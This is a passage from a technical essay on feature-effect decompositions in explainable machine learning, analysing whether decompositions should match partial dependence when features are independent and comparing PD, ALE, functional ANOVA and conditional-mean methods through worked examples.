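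This doesn't favour any other decomposition over PD. P6 applies to whatever function the analyst calls f, and PD satisfies it on both scales. An anchored decomposition would likewise show an interaction in the probabilities and none in the log-odds. But the analyst has to choose the scale first, and P6 doesn't help with that. A lender who wants to know how many more defaults the model predicts when x1 rises needs probabilities, since the 0.24 means about 240 more defaults per thousand applicants. Someone who wants to know how the model combines its evidence needs log-odds.

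Log-odds can also be impractical. Selbæk and Hammer consider log-odds arguably the more principled scale for an additive summary, but they explain classifiers in probabilities because tree ensembles often output exactly 0 or 1, where the log-odds are infinite. Replacing those outputs with slightly less extreme values avoids the infinities, but the choice of values can then determine the result. On one dataset where 60% of the predictions were 0 or 1, they measured an additive share of −2.11, which means the summed curves had about three times the squared error of the mean alone.

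### Dividing the variance

Analysts often want to know how much of a model's variation comes from each feature or interaction. The variance of a sum is the sum of the variances plus twice the covariance of each pair of terms. If the terms are correlated, their variances can add up to more or less than the variance of f, so we can't read them as shares of it. When the features are independent, the PD recipe gives uncorrelated terms, so their variances add up to the variance of f. In the running example, the shares are 3/7, 3/7 and 1/7.

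By contrast, the centred anchored decomposition that fixes the other feature at 1 has two main effects with variance 12/144 each and an interaction with variance 7/144. The three variances sum to 31/144, more than four times the variance of f. Each main effect alone varies more than f does, and the main effects' negative covariance with the interaction cancels the excess.

However, requiring uncorrelated terms does not single out PD. An anchor at 0 gives x1·x2 no main effects and assigns the whole variance of 7/144 to the interaction. These terms are uncorrelated because two of them are zero, and their variances add up to the total. Excluding this split requires a stronger condition. An interaction must be uncorrelated with every function of fewer of its features, not just with the main effects that the method reports. Here the interaction, x1·x2 − 1/4, fails this condition because it is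 correlated with x1.

Under the stronger condition, an interaction contains nothing that a one-feature function could explain, so the main effects already explain as much as they can. This is the least-squares property again. The variance argument and the argument about additive summaries therefore both depend on a preference for explaining f with as few features at a time as possible. The variance argument gives people who want variance shares an extra reason to accept P6, but it is not independent support.

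### Effects that average out

The usual complaint about PD is that an average can hide an effect, as it did for x1·x2 with x2 uniform between −1 and 1. In the simplest version, x2 is independent of x1 and equally likely to be +1 or −1. The PD of x1 is again flat at zero, because raising x1 raises the prediction in half the cases and lowers it by the same amount in the other half. An analyst who looked only at this curve would conclude that x1 doesn't matter.

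The decomposition still contains the effect, because its interaction term, x1·x2, is the whole model. The flat curve is also the best available one-feature summary. Replacing it with the line x1, which is exactly right for half of the cases, doubles the mean squared error. The additive share is zero, so an analyst who reports it along with the curve will see that the curve leaves out the whole effect. The complaint therefore applies to reading main effects alone, which P6 doesn't require.

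In practice, though, many people look only at one-feature plots. *Tackling the XAI Disagreement Problem with Regional Explanations* (Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which one feature acts as a switch. The model outputs feature a if feature s is at least zero, and feature b otherwise. All the features are independent and uniform between −1 and 1. Features a and b have main effects of a/2 and b/2, and s has none. The variance of the model is 1/3, and half of it comes from the interactions of s with a and b.

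Laberge and colleagues compare three measures of a feature's importance: the variance of its PD curve, the mean of its squared Shapley values, and a version of permutation importance, which is the mean squared change in the prediction when we average out the feature. For s, the three measures are 0, 1/24 and 1/6. The third measure gives s the same importance as a and b. Laberge and colleagues show that all three use the same terms and differ only in how they treat interactions, so they agree when there are none. PD leaves interactions out, Shapley values divide each one equally among its features, and permutation importance counts each one in full for every feature involved.

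Their solution is to split the data into regions where the model has weaker interactions and explain each region separately. In the example, their algorithm splits s at 0.02, close to the true switching point. Above that value the model equals a, so the PD of a has a slope of 1 instead of 1/2. Features that are independent overall remain independent inside each such region, so P6 applies there too. On six real datasets, splitting the data could make the explanations agree better.

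Interactions become harder to find as their order rises. If f is the product of three independent features, each +1 or −1 with equal probability, the PD of every single feature and every pair is flat. Only the term for all three features differs from zero. With ten features, an analyst would have to check all 120 triples to be sure of finding it.

In *Null importance*, Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026) use the two coin tosses from the earlier example, with the third value, whether the tosses differ, as the outcome. The two tosses together determine the outcome, but even a plot of its full distribution would look the same for heads and tails of either toss. They prove that if a feature is independent of the others and adds no information about the outcome once the others are known, it also carries no information about the outcome by itself. The coins show that the converse can fail when features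 interact. So when a feature is independent of the others, a sloping PD curve shows that the prediction depends on it, but a flat curve doesn't rule out dependence.

### Marginal and conditional averages

The third argument for P6 comes from a dispute about whether to use marginal averages, as PD does, or conditional ones, as the conditional-mean curve does. The choice matters most in work on Shapley values.

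Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue for marginal averages because they consider it a mistake to credit a feature that the model never uses. In their example, the model returns x1 and ignores x2, but the two features are always equal, and each is 0 half the time and 1 the other half. Knowing x2 reveals x1, so the conditional method credits both features. When both equal 1, the prediction is 1/2 above average, and the conditional method gives each feature 1/4. The marginal method gives the full 1/2 to x1.

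Critics object that marginal averages include predictions for impossible cases, such as x1 = 1 and x2 = 0 in this example.

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that neither marginal nor conditional averages are right in general. Marginal averages are "true to the model" because they give credit only to features that the model uses. Conditional averages are "true to the data" because they account for how the features vary together. Two experiments illustrate when each is useful.

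Chen and colleagues trained a model to predict defaults on loans from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lending site. For each applicant, they ranked the features by marginal and by conditional Shapley values, then reset up to ten features in ranked order, one at a time, to their average values. The predicted risk fell much faster with the marginal ranking. The conditional ranking included some features that the model didn't use, and resetting those didn't change the prediction.

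The second experiment used the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients. Chen and colleagues simulated a drug response as the summed activity of 40 of these genes plus noise, then fitted a lasso, a linear model that tends to keep only a few features from each correlated group. This time the conditional ranking recovered more of the 40 genes, because it spread credit to correlated genes that the lasso had left out. A biologist choosing genes to test next would want such a ranking, since the model is only a means of finding the genes that affect the response.

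Both results depend on correlation. In a smaller simulation, Chen and colleagues used the model x1 + 2·x2 + 3·x3, where each feature has mean 0 and variance 1, and explained a case where every feature equals 1. When the features are independent, the conditional and marginal methods both give 1, 2 and 3. If x2 and x3 are jointly normal with a correlation of 0.8, the conditional values become 1, 2.4 and 2.6, while the marginal values stay the same.

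*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still describes the choice between marginal and conditional averages as a source of controversy. The dispute disappears when the features are independent, because the two averages are then equal. PD is the average that supporters of marginal averages already want, and supporters of conditional averages can accept it in this case because it equals the conditional mean. P6 requires agreement with PD only when the features are independent, so both sides can accept it without changing their position.

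According to *Why You Should Not Trust Interpretations in Machine Learning* (2024), Grömping went further in 2020 and argued that PD plots are conceptually sounder than conditional-mean or ALE plots. P6 doesn't depend on that view.

This makes P6 neutral between two ways of averaging over the data, but not among all methods. Both ways assume that an explanation should average over cases from the features' own distribution. Someone who explains a prediction by comparing it with one chosen reference case does not make that assumption, and the agreement between the two averaging methods gives them no reason to.

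### What partial dependence says about causes

PD also has a causal meaning, which could make it more than a convenient point of agreement. Zhao (2024), in *Causal Perspectives on "Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables"*, separates explaining a machine from explaining the real world, two problems that people often confuse.

To explain a model, we ask how its output would change if we changed an input. Janzing and colleagues distinguish the real temperature on a given day from the number that someone enters into the model. Entering 25 instead of 10 changes that number but leaves the entries for humidity, wind and season as they were. The other inputs therefore keep their joint distribution, and the average output after the change is the partial dependence at 25. This argument assumes only one causal fact, that the model's inputs determine its output, so it holds whether or not the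 features depend on one another.

The second problem is what would happen to actual bicycle rentals if the weather became warmer. Zhao and Hastie (2019), in *Causal Interpretations of Black-Box Models*, noticed that PD has the same formula as the back-door adjustment, a standard way to estimate a causal effect from data without an experiment. Let Y be the real outcome, and let do(X1 = x1) mean that someone sets the feature to x1 instead of finding it there. The adjustment is

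E[Y | do(X1 = x1)] = ∫ E[Y | X1 = x1, X_rest = x_rest] · p(x_rest) dx_rest.

If the model is accurate, f equals the conditional average of Y inside the integral, so the right-hand side is PD_1(x1). The two sides are equal only under certain assumptions. Zhao and Hastie use Pearl's back-door criterion, which requires that X1 affects none of the other features and that those features together block every path by which a common cause could link X1 and Y. The table shows what independence of the recorded features contributes.

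| Assumption | For the model's output | For the real outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Given the other features, cases with different values of X1 are otherwise comparable | Always true | Independence does not guarantee it |
| Setting X1 to a value has the same result as finding it there | Always true | Independence does not guarantee it |
| Every value of X1 occurs with every plausible combination of the other features | Not needed, since f accepts any input | Independence guarantees it |
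| f is the true average outcome for each combination of features | Not needed | Independence does not guarantee it |
| No other feature is an effect of X1 | Not needed | Independence does not guarantee it |

A PD curve may not show a causal effect even when features are independent. In an example from Zhao and Hastie, students' grades depend on how many hours they study, and a teacher fits a model that predicts hours from grades. The PD curve slopes upwards, but giving a student extra points will not change how long they studied. The model has only one feature, so dependence between features cannot be why the causal reading fails.

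Independence removes one source of error. In Zhao and Hastie's analysis of house prices in 506 areas around Boston, homes farther from the main employment centres were generally worth more. But when they held the other features fixed in a random forest, moving closer to the centres raised the predicted price, mainly at very short distances. They suggest the raw trend is indirect, for example because central districts may have more crime. If distance were independent of the other features, the PD curve would equal the conditional mean, so the two trends could not point in opposite directions.

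Zhao gives an example in which one feature affects another even though the two are independent. Let X1 and Z be independent, each +1 or −1 with equal probability, and let X2 = X1·Z. Then X1 and X2 are independent, although changing X1 in the real world always flips X2. Suppose the model is f = x2. The PD of x1 is flat, and the average causal effect of X1 is indeed zero, because the prediction rises for half of the cases and falls for the other half. But changing X1 changes every individual prediction. This time the effect isn't in the interaction term either, because f does not depend on x1 and so the decomposition has no terms for x1.

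If an experimenter assigns X1 at random, it is independent of everything settled before the assignment, including things nobody recorded. Raskutti and colleagues prove that in this case a feature has no causal effect on the distribution of the outcome exactly when it is statistically independent of the outcome, provided that the second assumption in the table holds and the experiment can assign every value of interest. Independence among the recorded features in ordinary data does not give the same guarantee, because those features may still depend on things nobody recorded.

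ALE also has a causal interpretation, which Zhao relates to a feature's direct effect. For a yes/no feature, ALE averages f(1, X_rest) − f(0, X_rest) over the cases where the feature is 0, while PD averages the same difference over all cases. If the feature is independent of the rest, the cases where it is 0 are representative of all cases, so ALE and PD give the same causal effect on the model's output and the same curve.

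### Independent under which distribution?

All these arguments refer to the features' distribution, which could be that of the training data, that of the population in which people will use the model, or one that a researcher designs. The features may be independent under one of these distributions but dependent under another. Even if they are independent under all of them, the answers can differ, as they did when we stretched the range of x2.

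For example, let f = x1·x2, where x1 is uniform between 0 and 1 and x2 is 1 for people with a certain medical condition and 0 for everyone else. The two features are independent. 10% of the population has the condition, but a study recruits equal numbers of people with and without it.

| Distribution | PD slope of x1 | Variance share of x1 | Variance share of x2 | Variance share of the interaction |
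|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population, 10% with the condition | 0.1 | 3% | 73% | 24% |
| Study, 50% with the condition | 0.5 | 20% | 60% | 20% |

Both rows describe the same model, and each satisfies P6 and gives the closest additive summary for its own distribution. Neither row is the correct decomposition of f itself. An analyst who wants to predict the average effect of x1 in the population needs the first row, even if all the training data came from the study.

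A defender of P6 can reply that the distribution is an input to the method, so P6 compares a method's result with PD under the same distribution. On this reading, two analysts who use different distributions are answering different questions, and P6 doesn't require their results to agree.

The two sides agree only when the real features are independent, so an analyst can't settle the disagreement by shuffling every column of a dataset separately. Marginal and conditional averages are equal in the shuffled data, and any method that meets P6 must return functional ANOVA there. But in the bicycle data, shuffling creates snowy winter days at 30 degrees. The model's predictions for those days are guesses, and people who want explanations to be true to the data will object to the shuffled distribution itself.

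Engineers who study a simulation often avoid this problem because they choose the distribution of its inputs. They can make the inputs independent, and the simulation computes an output for each combination instead of extrapolating from past cases. Partial dependence then describes the simulation over the range they chose. A trained model can have the same advantage if its training data came from an experiment that varied the features independently. If the data came from observation, choosing an independent distribution afterwards makes the formulas agree but does not make the model more reliable on combinations missing from that data.

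## Whether the requirement is too strong or too weak

Iwasawa and Matsumori had doubts about P6 from the start, writing in the February 2024 version of their paper that there is "room for discussion" about whether such a strong requirement is needed. In the April revision, they call P6 "necessary" for excluding senseless decompositions, but in the next sentence they call that necessity debatable. They also recommend exploring methods that violate P6.

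Apley and Zhu's list of ALE's good properties, which inspired several of the other requirements, contains nothing like P6, although ALE satisfies it.

P6 can be criticized as too strong because it leaves no choice of explanation when features are independent, and as too weak because it imposes no constraint when they are even slightly dependent.

### One permitted answer

When the features are independent, P6 determines every term, and the other five requirements follow from it. To show this, let A_J be the operator that turns a function into its partial dependence on J. In this notation, the alternating sum that follows from P6 is

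H_J = Σ (−1)^(|J| − |J'|) · A_J', summing over all subsets J' of J.

We can check the other requirements against this formula:

- **P1:** For the empty set, the formula gives the mean. For any other J, all the functions A_J'(g) have the same mean as g, and half of them have a minus sign, so the term averages zero.
- **P2:** Suppose g ignores some feature j in J. Adding j to a set J' then leaves A_J'(g) unchanged, so the subsets of J cancel in pairs. A function with no joint part in J is a sum of functions like g, so its term for J is zero.
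- **P3:** If g depends only on the features in J, there is nothing to average over. A_J(g) is therefore g, as P3 requires.
- **P5:** Suppose we extract the term for another set K from the term for J. If K contains a feature outside J, P2 makes the result zero. If not, K lacks some feature of J, so the extraction averages over that feature. The term for J averages zero over each of its features, so the result is again zero.
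- **P4:** This follows from P3 and P5, as before.

When features are independent, functional ANOVA is the only decomposition that satisfies P6, so anyone who wants a different one in that case has to reject P6.

Without P6, however, the other five requirements allow almost anything once features interact. Take two features between 0 and 1, and for any function g let

c(g) = g(1, 1) − g(1, 0) − g(0, 1) + g(0, 0).

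The number c(g) is 0 for every additive function and 1 for x1·x2. We can define a new method by starting from the PD-based decomposition, adding 100·c(g)·(x1 − 1/2) to the main effect of x1, and subtracting the same amount from the interaction. Additive functions keep their correct terms because c(g) is 0 for them. The method satisfies the two conditions in Iwasawa and Matsumori's theorem that guarantee P1 to P5. But if x1 and x2 are independent and uniform, it gives x1·x2 a main effect of 100.5·(x1 − 1/2), although the function's slope in x1 is never more than 1. We could have used any other curve in x1 that averages zero in place of 100·(x1 − 1/2).

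The five requirements therefore permit any main effect for x1·x2, while P6 permits only one. Someone who finds P6 too strong still needs another condition to restrict the main effect.

### Is the requirement circular?

A critic could also call P6 circular. The six requirements are supposed to be a test of decomposition methods, but P6 requires the other methods to match the PD-based method, which is then bound to pass. Iwasawa and Matsumori also don't explain why the excluded decompositions are senseless, so the critic may suspect that they were excluded only because they disagree with PD.

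The best reply is that a condition stated without PD leads to the same decomposition. Every term except the constant must average to zero over each of its own features, with its other features held fixed. As we have seen, functional ANOVA meets this condition. To show that no other decomposition does, take any decomposition that meets it and average f over all the features outside a set J. Since the features are independent, every term that contains a feature outside J averages to zero, and the terms for J and its subsets don't change. Those terms therefore add up to the average of f, which is the partial dependence on J, as P6 requires.

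The splits of x1·x2 discussed earlier have the interaction term (x1 − α)(x2 − β). Averaging this term over x2 gives (x1 − α)(1/2 − β), which is zero at every x1 only if β is 1/2. Averaging over x1 shows that α must also be 1/2.

One reason to want this condition, unrelated to PD, is that without it an "interaction" can contain an effect that one feature has by itself, as x1·x2 − 1/4 does.

This answers the charge that P6 simply assumes PD, but the condition still assumes averaging. If we instead require a term to be zero whenever one of its features is at its reference value, we get the anchored decomposition. Both conditions are simple and determine every term, so those properties give no reason to prefer averages to reference points. We need arguments about what the terms are for, such as the one about the closest additive summary.

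Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, arrive at PD in a different way. They score each feature for a single prediction, starting with models so simple that the right scores seem clear. Each of these models outputs 1 inside a rectangle and 0 outside it. Suppose the rectangle lies within the unit square and contains the points with x1 between a and b and x2 between c and d. The first feature then scores d − c if x1 is between a and b, and 0 otherwise.

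Taimeskhanov and Garreau approximate any continuous model by a grid of small rectangles, each multiplied by the model's value there, and add up the scores. As the rectangles shrink, the first feature's score approaches the average of f(x1, y) over all y between 0 and 1. They point out that this is the partial dependence on x1 when the second feature is uniform.

The averaging comes from the factor d − c, which is the share of x2 values for which the rectangle model can output 1, so the score of a single rectangle is already its PD. Taimeskhanov and Garreau justify the factor by arguing that if the rectangle covers nearly all values of x2, the output depends mostly on x1. Without a factor like this, the scores would be inconsistent. If every rectangle gave the first feature a score of 1, cutting one rectangle in two along x2 would raise the score to 2 without changing the model.

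But factors other than length also work. We could give a score of 1 to rectangles that include x2 = 1/2 and 0 to those that don't. Cutting a rectangle in two would still leave the total unchanged, and the score for a general model would become f(x1, 1/2), which is the anchored curve. So this argument also leads to PD only if we choose to average.

### Weaker requirements

A weaker version of P6 would apply only to single features. The constant plus the main effect of x1 would have to equal PD_1 when the features are independent, but the interactions could differ from those of functional ANOVA. With ten features, this version keeps 10 of the 1,022 equations that P6 adds to the other requirements.

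Iwasawa and Matsumori's hybrid decomposition, which uses ALE for the main effects and representative values for the interactions, meets this version. It satisfies P6 in full when there are only two features, but with three it can hide an interaction between two of them. Let f = x1·x2·x3, with the features independent and uniform between 0 and 1. In functional ANOVA, the main effects account for 73% of the variance, the three two-feature interactions for 24% and the three-feature interaction for 3%. Suppose the hybrid uses 0 as the representative value of every feature. Fixing any feature at 0 makes the product 0, so the two-feature interactions all vanish, even from plots of every pair, and the three-feature term accounts for 27% of the variance.

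Zero is an extreme choice, and with 1/2 the hybrid matches functional ANOVA exactly. But a requirement for main effects alone can't exclude zero. Extending the requirement to pairs would use 55 of the 1,022 equations and cover nearly everything people plot.

We could also require less agreement with PD. When x1 changes from one value to another, the prediction changes by an amount that depends on x2. We could require the change in x1's main effect to lie between the smallest and largest of these amounts. For x1·x2 on the unit square, this limits the slope to between 0 and 1. It excludes the slope of 100.5 and an anchor of −1, but allows any anchor within the range of the data. Requiring the effects to stay the same when the units change would not exclude the slope of 100.5, because the method that produces it can define c(g) using each feature's lowest and highest values and measure x1 as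 a fraction of its range.

This range condition leaves only part of P6 in dispute. If x2 has finitely many values, a linear method that meets the condition must compute the change in the main effect as a weighted average of the changes at those values, with weights that don't depend on f. The weights can't be negative, because a negative weight on one value would make the main effect fall for a function that rises at that value and stays flat at the others. P6 adds only that each weight must equal the probability of the corresponding value. An anchored method instead puts all the weight on one value, and a hospital that averages over the national population uses the national proportions as weights.

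Taimeskhanov and Garreau prove more generally that any linear score that varies continuously with the model is an integral of f with respect to some measure, which works like a set of weights that may be negative. If every nonnegative model gets a nonnegative score, the weights are nonnegative too. In their framework, choosing a method means choosing these measures, and nothing requires the measures to match the data.

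### A method defined by cases

The opposite complaint is that P6 is too weak, because it applies only when the features are exactly independent. To see how little it requires otherwise, consider a method defined by two cases:

1. If the features are independent, use functional ANOVA.
2. If they are not, use the centred anchored decomposition with every reference value at 1.

This method meets all six requirements. When the features are independent, it is functional ANOVA, which meets them all. When they are dependent, it is the anchored decomposition, which meets the first five, and P6 doesn't apply. The method is also linear under any given distribution, so it counts as an interaction decomposition.

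Its results make no sense near independence. Let x1 and x2 each be uniform between 0 and 1, with the joint density

1 + ε·(2·x1 − 1)(2·x2 − 1),

where ε is a number between −1 and 1. The correlation between the features is ε/3, and they are independent only if ε is 0. For f = x1·x2, PD gives x1 a slope of 1/2 whatever ε is. The method defined by cases gives 1/2 when ε is 0 and 1 when ε is 0.003, where the correlation is 0.001. It would take about four million rows to distinguish that correlation from zero, so an analyst could hardly ever know which case applied.

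The difficulty is worse if the distribution is the table of data itself, as it usually is when analysts compute these averages. The features in a table are exactly independent only if every combination of values occurs in the right proportion, as in a designed experiment that tries each combination equally often. In a table of measurements where no value of x1 occurs twice, x1 identifies the row and therefore x2, so P6, taken literally, would never apply.

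Nobody would recommend this method, and a defender of P6 could say that P6 is meant for methods such as ALE, which use the same formula for every distribution. But this restriction is hard to state formally, because a single formula can include a measure of dependence and behave differently when that measure changes.

### Adding continuity

A continuity condition would exclude the method defined by cases. It would require the terms to approach those of functional ANOVA as the distribution of the features approaches an independent one. In the example, the slope would have to approach 1/2 as ε approaches 0, but it stays at 1 for every nonzero ε.

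What else the condition excludes depends on how we measure closeness between curves. Suppose x1 and x2 are independent and uniform, except that x2 is always 1 when x1 is within 0.001 of 0.6, which affects 0.2% of cases. For f = x1·x2, PD at x1 = 0.6 rises only from 0.3 to 0.3006. The ALE curve is twice as steep inside the narrow band, which raises the curve to the right of the band by only 0.001. But the conditional-mean curve at x1 = 0.6 jumps from 0.3 to 0.6, because every case there now has x2 = 1. The conditional-mean curve equals PD under exact independence, yet continuity rules it out if we compare curves point by point, though not if we compare them by their average difference over all cases.

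Continuity also says nothing about how quickly the terms may change. Let ρ be the correlation between the two features, and build a decomposition from the rough operators

w · (PD) + (1 − w) · (anchored at 1),

where w is 1 − 1,000·|ρ|, or 0 if that is negative. The mixture passes the theorem's conditions because both of its parts pass the ones for P1 to P5, and w is 1 when the features are independent. The terms now change continuously, but at a correlation of 0.001 the slope for x1·x2 has already reached 1.

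To exclude this method, we would also have to limit how fast the terms can change. Even then, P6 would extend only to features that are nearly independent. With the more gradual weight w = 1 − |ρ|, the slope at a correlation of 0.9 is 0.95, almost the same as for the anchored decomposition.

Taimeskhanov and Garreau impose a continuity condition on changes in the model, with the distribution held fixed. If the largest gap between the predictions of a sequence of models and those of f shrinks to zero, the models' scores must approach the scores for f. The method defined by cases satisfies this condition because averaging a function and evaluating it at a reference point are both continuous in this sense.

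### Frameworks without the requirement

Other general accounts of explanation methods have no requirement like P6. Gevaert and Saeys describe methods by how they remove features from a model, and require only that the result not depend on the removed features and that removing nothing leave the model unchanged. Neither condition involves averages, so replacing a feature with a constant satisfies both, as does training a new model without that feature. The framework also includes the trivial decomposition that puts the whole function into the term for all the features, which P2 and P3 would exclude.

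Gevaert and Saeys define several axioms, but they say that a method can be valuable without satisfying them. They use the axioms to describe what a method guarantees, so that people can choose the one that suits their purpose. They have good reason to be cautious, because plausible axioms can conflict. Their functional symmetry axiom requires that if swapping two features never changes the model's output, the features get equal scores whenever their values are equal. Suppose f = x1 + x2, with x1 uniform between 0 and 1 and x2 uniform between 0 and 2. At x1 = x2 = 0.6, the main effects are 0.1 and −0.4, because each feature is measured from its own mean. Any method that meets P1 to P3 gives these main effects, so it violates functional symmetry if we treat them as scores.

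Taimeskhanov and Garreau go further and argue that common axioms are too restrictive. They consider three axioms for scores:

- **Completeness:** the scores add up to the prediction minus the prediction at a baseline.
- **Sensitivity:** a feature that the model ignores gets a score of zero.
- **Linearity:** the scores for a sum of models are the sums of their scores.

They prove that for smooth models, and under a further continuity assumption, any method that meets these axioms gives each feature its slope times its distance from the baseline, plus a remainder whose size depends on how strongly the model curves. They therefore give up completeness and sensitivity and keep only linearity.

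This criticism is convincing for models that are nearly linear, but less so when features interact. For x1·x2 at x1 = 0.6 and x2 = 0.9, with a baseline of zero, slope times value gives each feature 0.54. These scores add up to 1.08, but completeness requires a total of 0.54, so the remainder has to subtract half. The axioms allow 0.27 for each feature, but they also allow 0.54 for one and 0 for the other. Like P1 to P5, the axioms determine the answer for additive models but not how to treat interactions. P6 is restrictive in a different way because it also determines how to treat interactions.

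Fumagalli and colleagues leave the choice to the user. One of the four questions in their guide for practitioners is how much the explanation should reflect the distribution of the features. The answer "not at all" corresponds to a fixed baseline, "partly" to the marginal averages used in PD, and "fully" to conditional averages. P6 would rule out the fixed baseline, except for functions where it happens to match PD.

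In one simulation with four features, the three versions differed only when the features were correlated. They agreed under independence because the model was multilinear, the exceptional case where a baseline at the means matches the other two versions. The simulation therefore doesn't show that all reasonable methods agree under independence.

Sarpong and Commey (2026) argue in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that choosing a method means choosing which axioms to keep. They survey methods that give each feature a score for a single prediction, and cite a comparison of six such methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Because the methods start from different assumptions, they think it is usually wrong to ask which explanation is correct. They list marginal averages, conditional averages and a single reference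 point as three standard ways to define the prediction when only some features are known, and propose a checklist for reporting such choices.

Their survey doesn't cover feature-effect curves, but the same view fits P6 well. An analyst who wants averages over the data can keep P6, and one who wants comparisons with a reference case can drop it and report the reference case. However, a list of axioms may not be enough to identify a method. ALE and the method defined by cases both satisfy P1 to P6, so a report that listed only these six requirements would not show which method an analyst had used.

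## What the requirement leaves open when features are dependent

The six requirements determine a single decomposition when features are independent, but methods that meet all six can disagree when features are dependent. This can happen even when the function being explained is just a product of two features.

### One product, four main effects

Let f = x1·x2, where both features follow the standard normal distribution (mean 0, variance 1) and have correlation r. The mean prediction is r. Among cases with a given value of x1, x2 averages r·x1 and x2² averages r²·x1² + 1 − r².

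The PD of x1 is x1 times the overall mean of x2, which is zero, so the curve is flat. The conditional-mean curve uses the mean of x2 among cases with that value of x1, which gives r·x1², or r·(x1² − 1) after centring. ALE averages the slope of f in the x1 direction, which is x2, among cases with X1 = z. This average is r·z, and integrating it gives r·x1²/2 plus a constant, or (r/2)·(x1² − 1) after centring.

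Generalized functional ANOVA takes one more step. The two features play the same role, so we can try the main effects a·(x1² − 1) and a·(x2² − 1) for some number a. The interaction term must be uncorrelated with every function of x1, so it has to average zero at each value of x1. Averaging the whole decomposition at a fixed x1 therefore gives

r·x1² = r + a·(x1² − 1) + a·r²·(x1² − 1),

which means that a = r/(1 + r²).

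All four main effects are multiples of x1² − 1. The last column of the table shows how much of the variance of f we can explain at r = 0.5 by adding both main effects to the mean prediction.

| Method | Multiple of (x1² − 1) | At r = 0.5 | Variance explained at r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PD | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| ALE | r/2 | 0.25 | 55% |
| Generalized functional ANOVA | r/(1 + r²) | 0.4 | 64% |
| Conditional mean | r | 0.5 | 60% |

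Every multiple is zero when r is zero, as P6 requires. P6 doesn't restrict the multiple at other values of r, and the methods differ even at r = 0.1, where the multiples are 0, 0.05, 0.099 and 0.1. A method could also use −5·r. To build one, we could multiply −5·r·(x1² − 1) by a number that is 1 for x1·x2 and 0 for every additive function, then add the product to the PD main effect and subtract it from the interaction. This method would still meet all six requirements.

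(Iwasawa and Matsumori's framework assumes that features have a bounded range, which normal features do not. Cutting off the distribution ten standard deviations from the mean would fix this without visibly changing any of these numbers.)

Apley discusses the PD and ALE curves for this function and doubts that either is more meaningful. If r is large and positive, cases with a high x1 usually have a high x2, so raising x1 raises their predictions. Cases with a low x1 usually have a negative x2, so raising x1 lowers theirs. ALE's U-shaped curve shows this pattern and PD's flat line does not. But Apley calls the debate "largely academic", because with such a strong interaction nobody should read the main effects alone.

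That answer is less helpful to the many people who only look at one-feature plots. For them it matters how well the sum of the curves summarises the model, and here PD does worst. The PD curves give the closest additive summary when the features are independent, but with two dependent features the main effects of generalized functional ANOVA give the closest one, because the error of their sum averages zero at every value of each feature. Anyone who accepted P6 to get the closest additive summary therefore has a reason to abandon PD once the features are correlated.

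The conditional mean has the opposite fault. It counts the effect that the features share twice, and the error grows with the correlation. As r approaches 1, x1·x2 approaches x1², and the conditional-mean curves give nearly all of this effect to each feature, while ALE and generalized functional ANOVA give about half to each. At r = 0.9, the sum of the conditional-mean curves explains 34% of the variance, compared with 98% for ALE and 99% for generalized functional ANOVA.

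With more than two features, the closest additive summary can assign an effect to a feature that the model doesn't use. Suppose x1 and x2 are independent, each +1 or −1 with equal probability, and x3 equals their product in 90% of cases and its negative in the rest. For f = x1·x2, the closest sum of one-feature functions is 0.8·x3. Maximum interpretation decomposition with m = 1 returns 0.8·x3. Generalized functional ANOVA treats x1·x2 as an interaction and assigns no effect to x3, because the product is uncorrelated with every function of x1 alone or x2 alone.

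### A sum of two features

For f = x1 + x2, with the same two correlated features, most of the disagreement disappears. PD gives x1 the main effect x1, and so does ALE, since the slope is 1 everywhere. Generalized functional ANOVA also gives x1, although Iwasawa and Matsumori dispute this, as discussed below. The conditional-mean curve is instead (1 + r)·x1, because x2 tends to be higher when x1 is higher.

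At r = 0.5, the two conditional-mean curves add up to 1.5·(x1 + x2), which overstates every deviation from the mean by half. The error grows with the number of features. For a sum of ten features with correlation 0.5 between every pair, each curve is 5.5 times as steep as it should be. If we continue the decomposition, it treats the remainder, −r·(x1 + x2), as an interaction, although the model has no interactions. The conditional-mean decomposition therefore meets P6 but fails P2 and additive recovery.

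Apley compares this error to omitted-variable bias in regression, where leaving out a correlated variable distorts the coefficient of the remaining one. ALE avoids the error because the two predictions it compares for each row use the same x2, so the contribution of x2 cancels.

### Why PD cannot be the standard under every distribution

A simpler rule than P6 would require agreement with PD whether or not the features are independent. That rule conflicts with P1 even for the function x1·x2. By P1, the constant is r and the main effect of x1 averages zero, so their sum averages r, but PD_1 is zero everywhere.

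We could remove that conflict by letting the two sides differ by a constant. The running totals would then determine every term up to a constant, and P1 would determine the constants, so the only remaining method would be the naive PD-based decomposition with its terms centred. Iwasawa and Matsumori prove that this method meets P1 to P3, but it fails P4 and P5 in the earlier example of x1·x2·x3, where all the features have mean zero and X1·X2 averages 1. So no method can match PD under every distribution, even up to constants, and also meet P1 to P5.

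This method reports −x3 as the term for both {1, 3} and {2, 3}. The main effect of x3 and the term for all three features each contain +x3, so the four copies cancel when we add the terms.

The mismatch arises because PD averages over x1 and x2 in two different ways. For the PD of x3, it averages the product x1·x2 over actual pairs of values, which gives 1. For the PD of {1, 3}, it fixes x1 and averages over x2 alone, which gives 0 for every x1, so averaging over x1 afterward also gives 0. If X1 and X2 were independent, both calculations would give the same number.

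The proper PD-based decomposition avoids this by subtracting the lower-order terms of the PD itself. For a pair, the formula is

f_12(x1, x2) = PD_12(x1, x2) − E[PD_12(x1, X2)] − E[PD_12(X1, x2)] − c,

where the constant c makes the term average zero.

The proper decomposition meets all six requirements, and its main effects are the centred PD curves under every distribution, so PD can always be the standard for single features. The conflict arises only for interactions in models with at least three features, because the naive and proper terms are the same when there are two.

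Hiabu and colleagues instead select a decomposition by a rule they call marginal identification, which amounts to requiring that the terms for a set and all its subsets add up exactly to the set's PD, whatever the distribution. For x1·x2 with correlation r, the constant is r, both main effects are −r and the interaction is x1·x2 + r. The main effects break P1 because they are the same for every value of the feature. P5 also fails, because the interaction has a main effect of its own, again −r.

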